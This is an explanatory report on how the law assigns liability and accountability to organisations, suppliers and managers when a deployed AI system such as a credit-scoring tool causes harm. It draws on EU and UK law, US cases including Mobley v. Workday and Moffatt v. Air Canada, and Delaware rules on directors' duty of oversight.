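# The responsibility gap in AI deployment: why organisations are liable for systems their managers cannot see into

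## What is the responsibility gap when an organisation deploys AI?

In the ethics and law of artificial intelligence, the responsibility gap arises when a machine that learns causes harm and nobody knew enough about the machine, or had enough control over it, to deserve the blame. Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. The term sometimes also refers to a more practical problem that has emerged since. An organisation that uses an AI system is usually legally liable for what the system does, although the organisation's managers often cannot find out how the system reached a given result.

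A lender might reject a personal loan application using a credit-decision system it bought from a software company. The software company built the system on a model that another company owns, runs on its own servers and sells access to. If the applicant believes the refusal is a mistake and challenges it, the lender has only the application, the score and a copy of the refusal letter on file. The software company holds the rules and thresholds behind the score, and only the model's owner can say which version of the model was running on the day of the decision, if it kept a record.

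The lender still owes the applicant an answer. EU lenders must assess whether a consumer can repay, according to the European Parliament's summary of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive. If the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, Article 18(8) entitles the consumer to "a clear and comprehensible explanation", including the logic and risks of the processing (text reproduced by Lawplayer). The lender must give this explanation, whoever wrote the software. Member states must apply these rules from 20 November 2026, Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported.

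Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a similar real case, in which a consumer failed to get credit because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, and asked for the logic behind it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether the score could itself count as an automated decision under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even though the bank made the final decision on the loan. The court held that it could, where the bank relied heavily on the score. According to Bird & Bird's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the court noted that the lender would probably not have the information needed to explain the score. If the court had ruled the other way, SCHUFA could have kept its method secret, and the bank would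 have had no explanation to pass on to the consumer.

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or model and supplies it to others, and a deployer uses one in its own work. The lender is a deployer. The software company and the model's owner are both providers, so this report calls the first the supplier and the second the model provider. A manager here is anyone at the lender with authority over buying, using or overseeing the system, from a team leader up to a director.

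Much of the confusion in this field comes from the looser word "responsible". Liability means being answerable in law, through compensation, a fine or some other sanction. Accountability means having to explain and justify an outcome to someone who can impose consequences, a definition that follows the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, quoted in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021). Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves resentment, censure or praise for what they did. A lender may have to compensate an applicant although nobody on its staff did anything blameworthy. Its head of lending may have to defend a refusal rate to the board without personally owing the applicant anything. An analyst who noticed that the system was rejecting sound applicants and kept quiet deserves blame even if the matter never reaches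 a court.

### Matthias's argument

According to Matthias, a person can be responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and can choose freely among suitable alternatives based on those facts. It is unjust to hold someone responsible without that knowledge and control.

Ordinary machines fit this condition well. The manufacturer describes in an operating manual what the machine will do, and in effect transfers control to the operator, who can then predict the machine's behaviour and accepts responsibility by switching it on. If the machine departs from the manual, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house with a candle that burned normally is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is at fault. Sometimes neither party has control. Matthias describes a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole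 while a technician steers it from Earth, with a sandstorm blocking the view and radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. He says nobody is responsible for that, and society shares the cost.

Learning machines enlarge this class of cases, because the programmer has progressively less influence over them and the operating environment has more. A programmer who writes instructions line by line can inspect and correct every one, so any error is the programmer's own. With an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, the programmer no longer fixes the order in which the program works but can still read the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights, which nobody can read as facts or rules, so the programmer can only run test cases and observe the output. A reinforcement learning system keeps learning by trial and error while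 in use, so its designer has to allow errors. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program. Autonomous agents act where their makers may not notice a fault until much later.

In one of Matthias's cases, an adaptive lift in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the best possible average, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had by then adjusted its own program to the building's traffic. In Matthias's view, a statistical assurance that, say, 97 per cent of lifts run close to their optimum does not settle who is responsible for a particular failure.

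Putting a person in charge of each machine will not always work either. The machine may have more information than its supervisor or act too fast, and sometimes supervision costs too much. Matthias also doubts that society will give up such machines, since some of their tasks, such as planetary exploration and automated diagnosis, have no simpler solution. The responsibility gap, in its original sense, is the resulting and growing set of harms for which no one had enough control to take responsibility.

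Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, so the argument covers liability as well as blame. But it concerns what would be just. A legislature can still impose liability on a party that lacked control, though whether it should is a separate question. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer who failed to advertise a lift's dangers properly might be responsible for selling it, even if not for the executive's half-hour delay. The same distinction applies to the lender, whose managers chose to use the credit system even if they could not foresee how it would treat one applicant.

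It is less clear how much of the rest fits a credit system. The model's weights are as unreadable as Matthias described, but a hosted model need not learn from the lender's applicants as the lift learns from its passengers. It may stay fixed until the model provider replaces it. To the lender, the effect can look much the same, because the system starts to behave differently without the lender having done anything. But in this case a company made the change, and somebody there may know about it.

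*Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists several philosophers who challenge or deny such gaps, but the term is still used in its original sense. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, applies it to AI agents (systems that plan and carry out several steps with software tools) when they hire people for errands that add up to a crime. The people may not know about the crime, and the software cannot have criminal intent.

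### Four gaps at one lender

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, of which Matthias identified one, and that gaps can also arise with systems that do not learn. They distinguish the gaps by the kind of responsibility that is missing.

Matthias's gap concerns culpability, which is blameworthiness for wrongdoing and rests on intention, knowledge or control. Suppose the lender's system has been turning down creditworthy applicants who recently changed jobs. The loan officer followed the score. The manager who bought the system relied on the supplier's test results, the supplier's engineers never saw this lender's applicants, and the model provider did not know that anyone was using its model for credit. Each of them has a fair excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced this pattern, known as "the problem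 of many hands", long before machine learning. AI makes it worse because its opacity makes the harm harder for any individual to foresee. The worry is that people with a standing excuse have less reason to take care, and that victims become less likely to receive compensation.

Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor cannot fulfil it, for example, if she cannot tell a patient why a diagnostic system reached its diagnosis. Similarly, the loan officer who telephones the applicant can read out the score, but she has no reasons of her own to offer and may not know whose reasons the score reflects. The same gap can open between colleagues, or between the lender's risk team and the supplier's engineers, when they have no occasion to discuss what the system is meant to achieve. Commercial secrecy widens the gap, because a supplier may fully understand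 its product and still decline to share the details.

Public accountability is the duty of public officials to explain their conduct to a public forum, so it applies to a private lender only by extension. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion shifts from the caseworkers who meet citizens towards programmers and data analysts, many of them at outside contractors whose work is hard to scrutinise. Discretion shifts in much the same way when a lender replaces its underwriters with a system bought from a supplier. A financial supervisor who asks about the lender's credit policy may find that part of it is in the supplier's code.

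Active responsibility is the duty to ensure, before anything goes wrong, that a system respects other people's rights and interests. People can fail in this duty because they do not recognise it, or because they recognise it but lack the skill or motivation to act. One manager at the lender might sincerely believe that only the supplier is responsible for testing for unfair refusals. Another might know that the lender shares this responsibility but approve the system anyway, because they have no training in what to look for and have to meet a target for processing times.

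The gaps in accountability and in active responsibility can remain even when the law is clear about who must pay. This is usually the case for an organisation that deploys AI.

### Liable without being able to see

The GDPR places its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find no basis for arguing that a controller escapes liability because its AI system acted autonomously. They report that the Dutch tax authority tried a similar argument after its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority maintained that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) reports that a German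 court took a similar position in June 2026 on the AI summaries in Google's search results. The court did not accept the argument that users could check the answers for themselves, and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) justifies looking to the deployer by pointing to the organisation's decisions about whether to use a system, how much authority to give it, which risks to accept and what evidence to keep. Liability can make organisations take more care over these decisions, but it does not alone let them know how a particular result came about.

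Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, consider what happens when someone challenges an automated outcome, such as a declined loan. They separate the question of which organisation bore the legal duty from the question of whether anybody can reconstruct the decision. EU law increasingly settles the question of duty. Reconstruction is harder because several companies may each control a part of what produced the decision, such as the model, the data, the surrounding software or the rules applied to the output, and people may have stepped in along the way. The organisation that must explain the decision often lacks the necessary evidence, including which version of the model was used. It lacks technical visibility, the practical ability to find out what a system did, with which inputs and settings,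 and why.

Nobody else in the chain has full information either. According to Reed and colleagues, the model's developer understands its limitations and known failure modes but not how a particular bank will use it. The companies in between adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The bank best understands its own use of the model but may not know about faults that others found earlier in the chain. Reed and colleagues argue that placing all the liability on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Microsoft funded the research, though the proposal would add to the duties of large AI developers.

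Matthias's original "responsibility gap" is a different complaint, that no person can fairly bear responsibility for the harm. In the organisational sense, someone is liable but lacked the knowledge or control that responsibility normally assumes. The two senses are easily confused. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap in a single sentence as both a mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control and a condition in which no human can appropriately answer for the system. The lender plainly fits the first description. It may not fit the second, since its managers chose the system and the terms on which they bought it.

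Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the existing concept defective and would divide it into the difficulty of identifying who is to blame and the misalignment of control. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, instead describes an "accountability vacuum" in hospitals that use AI, but adds that this does not mean the law is wholly absent. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* uses "liability gap" both when no party is liable and when the wrong party is. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses "enterprise responsibility gap" for cases where an organisation benefits from what an AI system does but evades liability for it, which is nearly the reverse of the lender's predicament.

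The table below sorts the parties to the loan by whether they are liable to the applicant and whether they can see how the refusal happened. The supplier and the model provider can each see their own part, but they are not automatically liable for a wrong output. Steep writes in the opinion piece *Unlimited Liability* that, as of early 2026, a claim against an AI vendor typically required negligence, misrepresentation or a specific duty of care. The table shows starting positions, which a statute or the facts of a case can change. After the CJEU's ruling, a scoring agency like SCHUFA sits closer to the top left, at least for the duty to explain.

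| | Can see how the refusal came about | Cannot see how the refusal came about |
|---|---|---|
| Liable to the applicant | No one in the example | The lender |
| Not automatically liable to the applicant | The supplier (its rules, thresholds and settings) and the model provider (its model and versions), each for its own part only | The applicant, who bears the refusal |

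## When is the organisation liable for harm done by an AI system it uses?

Whether the lender must compensate the applicant depends on the legal ground of the claim. A negligence claim fails if no reasonable lender could have foreseen harm of that kind, but a claim over discriminatory effects can succeed even if nobody at the lender suspected a problem. The table below sets out the main grounds, though details vary by country.

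| Ground | When the organisation is liable | What it must have known or been able to foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | It broke a promise to the claimant | Nothing, if it promised a result, though it pays only for losses the parties could have contemplated |
| Negligence | It owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm | That harm of this kind might follow, though not how the system would go wrong |
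| Negligent misrepresentation | It carelessly gave misleading information, and the claimant reasonably relied on it | Not that the information was false, only what reasonable care would have revealed |
| Discrimination by effect | Its practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification | Nothing |
| Strict product liability | It counts as the manufacturer of a defective product that caused injury or certain kinds of damage | Nothing, though it may escape if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
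| Breach of regulatory duty | It did not do what the rule requires | Depends on the rule; a fine may require carelessness, but seldom knowledge on the part of managers |

Most of these grounds are much older than AI, so courts have to adapt them to it. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, published a legal statement on how courts in England and Wales might do so. It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind the courts, but according to *AI liability clarified*, English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

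The UKJT defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, the UKJT traces the main legal difficulties to that autonomy: inputs are not a reliable guide to outputs, the reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over the results. Matthias thought that features like these could mean that nobody deserved the blame. The UKJT asked only whom a court would hold liable. It concludes that these features are no harder for courts to deal with than earlier new technologies were, and that judges can extend existing law by analogy.

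### Contract and negligence

The UKJT expects contracts to settle most disputes between companies in the AI supply chain. A company that promises a result is liable if it does not deliver it, however careful it was, while one that promises only to take reasonable care is liable on much the same basis as in negligence. Contract law offers little help to the lender's rejected applicant, who has no loan agreement to enforce. An existing borrower would have a stronger contract claim if the system cancelled a credit line that the lender had agreed to keep open.

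Where no contract applies, the usual claim is negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss of a foreseeable kind. Using AI often makes little difference to whether a duty exists. In the UKJT's example, a radiologist owes the patient a duty of care with or without software to help read the scan. The rejected applicant faces a difficulty that isn't specific to AI, because English courts rarely impose a duty to protect people from purely financial loss unless the defendant has assumed responsibility for it.

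If there is a duty, the court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. The UKJT expects that a professional who uses a new or untested system without first investigating it, or leaves its outputs without human oversight, is likely to be in breach. Someone who uses AI to provide services to others should also understand it sufficiently. A professional may even be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have.

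The court can look at earlier choices, which managers do control, without requiring the defendant to explain an individual output. If the lender's managers bought the credit system without testing it on past applications, they may have been careless even though they could not have predicted any particular score. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords held that a defendant could be liable for a foreseeable kind of injury even if it came about in an unforeseeable way. Where a lender owes a duty of care, it may therefore be enough that wrongful refusals were foreseeable, even if nobody could have guessed that the system would mark people down for changing jobs.

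Causation is harder to establish, because a court normally asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's breach, and with an AI system there may be no way to find out. If the model provider has replaced its model since the refusal, running the same application again may produce a different score, and nobody can say what the old version would have done with better data. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. It also suggests that if the defendant failed to keep relevant records, the court could draw inferences against it or view the claimant's evidence more generously. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where science could not establish the cause of an injury, the court accepted proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk. English courts have not yet extended that approach beyond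 personal injury.

Some organisations owe a stricter duty that they cannot pass on to anyone else. The UKJT's example is an NHS trust that uses a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. It could then seek a contribution from the developer.

The developer's liability to the injured person depends partly on how specialised its product is. The maker of a tool for reading scans may owe patients a duty of care if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to notice, and harmful. Releasing updates to deal with such risks may make a duty more likely, which A&O Shearman finds surprising because it could discourage developers from fixing problems. The maker of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently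 tested uses. Such a model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show that any one of them was foreseeable.

The UKJT leaves a narrow exception for a developer that creates a "source of danger" by releasing a system without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause harm. It expects such cases to be rare, and compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage.

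A negligence claim is therefore more likely to reach the lender or its supplier than the model provider. A&O Shearman calls companies in the supplier's position the "squeezed middle" because they may be unable to recover from the model provider what they owe others.

More autonomous systems could change this balance. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, takes the statement to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does by itself. But A&O Shearman reports that the UKJT thinks courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless tort law develops. When fewer human decisions come between the developer and the harm, the developer is the more obvious party to sue. But if the system behaves unpredictably, it is also harder to prove that the developer should have foreseen the harm.

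### Can the organisation blame the machine?

An employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This rule does not cover the credit system, although the system does work that an underwriter used to do. Vicarious liability requires someone else to have breached a legal duty, and an AI system has no legal duties because it is not a legal person. The employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses the system.

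This can leave the injured person worse off than if a human had made the mistake. If an underwriter breaches a duty of care to a customer, the lender is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. If the software makes the same error, the customer has to show that the lender or one of its staff made a careless decision, or rely on a ground that does not require fault. Treating the software as the organisation's own tool avoids some of this difficulty, and a Canadian tribunal did so in a dispute over an airline ticket.

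*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a passenger whose grandmother died in November 2022. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 in total and applied for the reduction within days. The airline refused to pay, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

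Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that it did not matter whether information there came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

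The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's description of what Air Canada's argument implied, although people often attribute it to the airline. The argument would have been weak even if a human had given the advice, since businesses are ordinarily responsible for what their representatives tell customers on their behalf.

The case also shows that a claimant may need to know little about the technology. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Rivers nevertheless found that the airline had not taken reasonable care, because the answer was wrong and the airline could not explain why customers should have trusted the other page more than the chatbot. The claim required carelessness, but because the airline offered no evidence of care, the misleading answer was largely enough to establish it. This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and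 a business that could document its testing might do better.

The UKJT takes a similar view of chatbots. If a business presents a chatbot as speaking with its authority, an English court is likely to treat the chatbot's statements as the business's own. The court is unlikely to attribute them to the developer of the underlying model. A clear notice that the answers are AI-generated and unreviewed makes liability less likely, although the business may still imply something about how it tested the tool. Fraud, however, requires a human to have known that a statement might be false, or not to have cared whether it was.

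A California statute in force since 1 January 2026 bars any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from using the defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (text in AGORA's *California AB 316*, 2025). Defendants keep every other affirmative defence and may present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

A Californian lender cannot argue that its model acted by itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill that prohibited this argument, found no example of a defendant succeeding with it. Two industry groups feared that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence about the AI system, but the final text expressly protects such evidence. A lender can still argue that no reasonable lender would have foreseen what the model did, which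 may have much the same effect in a negligence case. That argument is of little use in a claim that does not depend on foreseeability.

### Discrimination and the supplier as agent

An organisation can be liable under discrimination law for effects it neither intended nor noticed. In US employment law, a claimant does not have to prove intent to bring a disparate-impact claim, which challenges a practice that disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, such as older applicants. The employer can try to justify the practice, but not knowing about the effect is no defence. The UK's Equality Act has similar rules on indirect discrimination, which also apply to services such as lending.

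The leading US case on AI hiring, *Mobley v. Workday*, tests whether the supplier is liable as well. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that all the companies rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

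The federal discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let the disparate-impact claims continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Lin rejected the alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of advancing and rejecting applicants. In her reading, the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" and did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote.

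If this theory succeeds, applicants can hold a supplier directly liable for its part in the decision without suing any employer. The employers' own liability does not change. The theory also does not make the software a legal person, because the alleged agent is Workday, the company.

The weak point in the theory is control. In US common law, an agent acts subject to the principal's control, but an employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. On this view, employers control a system they cannot see into, because they can end the contract, switch off or reconfigure features, audit the outputs and override individual decisions. Matthias required far more control than this.

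Chang would separate suppliers that take a substantive part in decisions from those that only provide a tool, such as a database with no scoring. The lender's supplier would fall in the first group, with Workday, because its rules and thresholds produce the score. But Lin was interpreting employment statutes, and a court would have to find a similar basis in lending law.

In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring, and in April the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Private claimants can still sue, and Chang argues that neither step undermines Mobley's case, because the agency theory rests on the statute's wording and on common law.

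The case has grown since 2024. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim, which let other applicants join. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. On 6 March 2026 Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination (HR Dive, 2026). The same order dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. In June Lin again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026).

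The parties are now disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs also want to represent wider classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November 2026 in which Workday opposed those classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer chooses and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined the age claim. It adds that, in the plaintiffs' own declarations, applicants reported the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

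Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated, or whether Workday was the employers' agent. Even if the legal theory holds, many applicants may be unable to show that the software ever scored them.

### Software as a product

Strict product liability requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. The UKJT thinks that, in English law, such liability will rarely help people harmed by AI. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only as part of a physical product, such as an autonomous vehicle, and does not cover pure software or online services. In July 2025 the Law Commission announced that it would review how the Act treats software.

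The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It covers products that come onto the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and member states must put it into national law by that date. A directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. If a member state misses the deadline, claimants there must rely on its existing law, which the courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

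Article 4 defines a manufacturer as anyone who develops or produces a product, including for their own use, or who has someone else design or make it. Anyone who puts their name or trademark on a product and so presents themselves as its manufacturer also counts. A lender is therefore a manufacturer if it builds its own credit system, but not if it only buys and uses one. Under Article 8, a deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then putting it into service. Retraining a model for a new purpose could count as a substantial modification if it creates a risk that the original manufacturer had not allowed for. The maker of a defective component, such as the hosted model, can be liable alongside the manufacturer that built it into the product.

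The rejected loan applicant cannot use this directive, however, because under its recitals purely economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not trigger liability on their own. The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data, provided the data had no professional use at all. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system would have a far better claim.

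The directive also addresses the claimant's lack of information. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply. The same presumption applies if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect.

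A further presumption could matter most for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect, the causal link or both, even after disclosure, the court must presume what the claimant cannot prove, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but this may be difficult for a deployer that has become a manufacturer and still cannot see into the model. It only has to disclose the evidence it has, which may not be enough to prove that the system was sound.

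The managers' own knowledge hardly matters here. A manufacturer can escape liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. The defence does not help a company whose staff missed a defect that experts elsewhere could have found.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Applicants who suffer only financial loss therefore still depend on national fault rules, without this help in proving their case,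 unless they can use another ground such as data protection or discrimination law.

### Regulatory duties in the EU

A regulator can penalise an organisation even if nobody claims compensation. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the CJEU held that an organisation can be fined under the GDPR only if it committed the infringement intentionally or negligently. But the company's management need not have committed the infringement or known about it. A company could not avoid a fine just by proving that its directors didn't know how its credit system used personal data.

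The AI Act sets more specific duties for deployers of high-risk systems, a category that includes most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 26, the lender must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. It must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their case. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet some of the monitoring and record-keeping duties by complying with existing financial regulation.

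Most of these duties concern what the lender does, so it can breach them without knowing of any fault in the system. The duty to suspend, however, applies only if the lender has reason to suspect a problem. The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or, for larger companies, 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The article does not itself give the applicant a right to compensation.

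Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, with much heavier duties, if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards. The same happens if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. If the lender's staff started using a general-purpose chatbot to score loan applicants, the lender could become the provider of a high-risk system without having written any code. The original provider must then normally cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

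These rules do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The final text from the Council of the European Union (2026) sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The original general date was 2 August 2026.

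A provider that lawfully put at least one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The lender's supplier could therefore benefit by launching its product before December 2027. It is less clear what happens when the model provider later replaces the underlying model. The supplier would have to work out whether the replacement significantly changes its own product, perhaps with little information about what had changed.

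Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, with duties for both developers and deployers of high-risk systems, and later delayed its start from February 2026 to the end of June. HR Dive reported in March 2026 that the law would require employers that deploy such systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination. This standard is closer to negligence than to the disparate-impact rule in *Mobley*, because an employer that took reasonable care could meet it even if its system produced unequal results.

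## When do managers and directors answer personally?

When a court or regulator finds against the lender, the lender normally pays rather than the managers who bought and ran the credit system, because the lender is a legal person separate from its directors and staff. They are personally liable for legal wrongs they commit themselves, such as lying to a customer, but managing a company badly is rarely a wrong against its customers. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords held that a managing director did not have to compensate franchisees for his company's careless financial projections, because he had never personally assumed responsibility to them.

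A manager's lack of knowledge can protect them from personal liability even when the company is liable. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), a clothing company had infringed another company's trade marks and was liable whether or not anyone there knew of the infringement. The UK Supreme Court held that two of the company's directors did not share that liability because they had not known the facts that made its conduct wrongful.

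Delaware company law and UK financial regulation go further and can make managers answer for how they oversaw other people's work. In Delaware the damages go to the company, and in the UK a regulator imposes a fine or a ban, so the rejected applicant receives no money under either.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what American directors owe their companies. The leading case on oversight, *Caremark* (1996), concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after allegations that its employees illegally paid doctors for referring patients. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, which is known as a derivative suit. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system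 for reporting such problems to them, and that a sustained or systematic failure to do so could make them liable.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Shareholders must show that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or that they set one up and consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the directors must have known they were not doing their job. AmSouth, the bank in that case, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors still won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though it had not worked.

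The test amounts to bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Since 1986 Delaware has let companies excuse their directors in advance from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for acting in bad faith. Officers, the executives who run the company day to day, have less protection because a company cannot waive its own claims against them for gross negligence.

A director may breach the duty of oversight by never arranging to hear about problems with the lender's credit model, but not merely by failing to understand how the model works. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after three people died in a listeria outbreak from ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries, which sold little else. Managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria. The shareholders alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no procedure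 requiring managers to pass on bad results. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because neither regulatory compliance nor operational briefings were a system for telling the board about the company's most important safety risk.

Credit decisions are as central to a lender as food safety is to an ice cream maker. A board that received monthly figures on loan volumes but had no way of hearing about unlawful refusals could face a similar claim.

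The claim is much weaker where the board receives some reporting, even if it is poor. In December 2020 it emerged that hackers had used a product of the software company SolarWinds to break into its customers' systems. Shareholders complained that the directors had left cybersecurity to two committees and that the full board had not discussed it for more than two years. The Delaware Court of Chancery criticised the reporting but dismissed the claim in 2022 because the shareholders had not shown bad faith. Their failure to allege that the company had broken a cybersecurity law also counted against them. Shareholders would therefore have a better starting point if a credit system discriminated unlawfully than if a model merely lost money.

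In January 2023 the same court held for the first time that officers also owe the duty, according to King & Spalding's *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Corporate Officers Owe Duty of Oversight*. The case concerned sexual harassment at McDonald's. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster allowed the shareholders' claim against David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources, to proceed. They had adequately alleged that he "consciously ignored red flags", in the words of *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Derivative Claims*, by Millard, Frank and colleagues. An officer's duty mainly covers their own department. The lender's head of lending would have to arrange to receive information about the credit system, and to report serious problems to the board.

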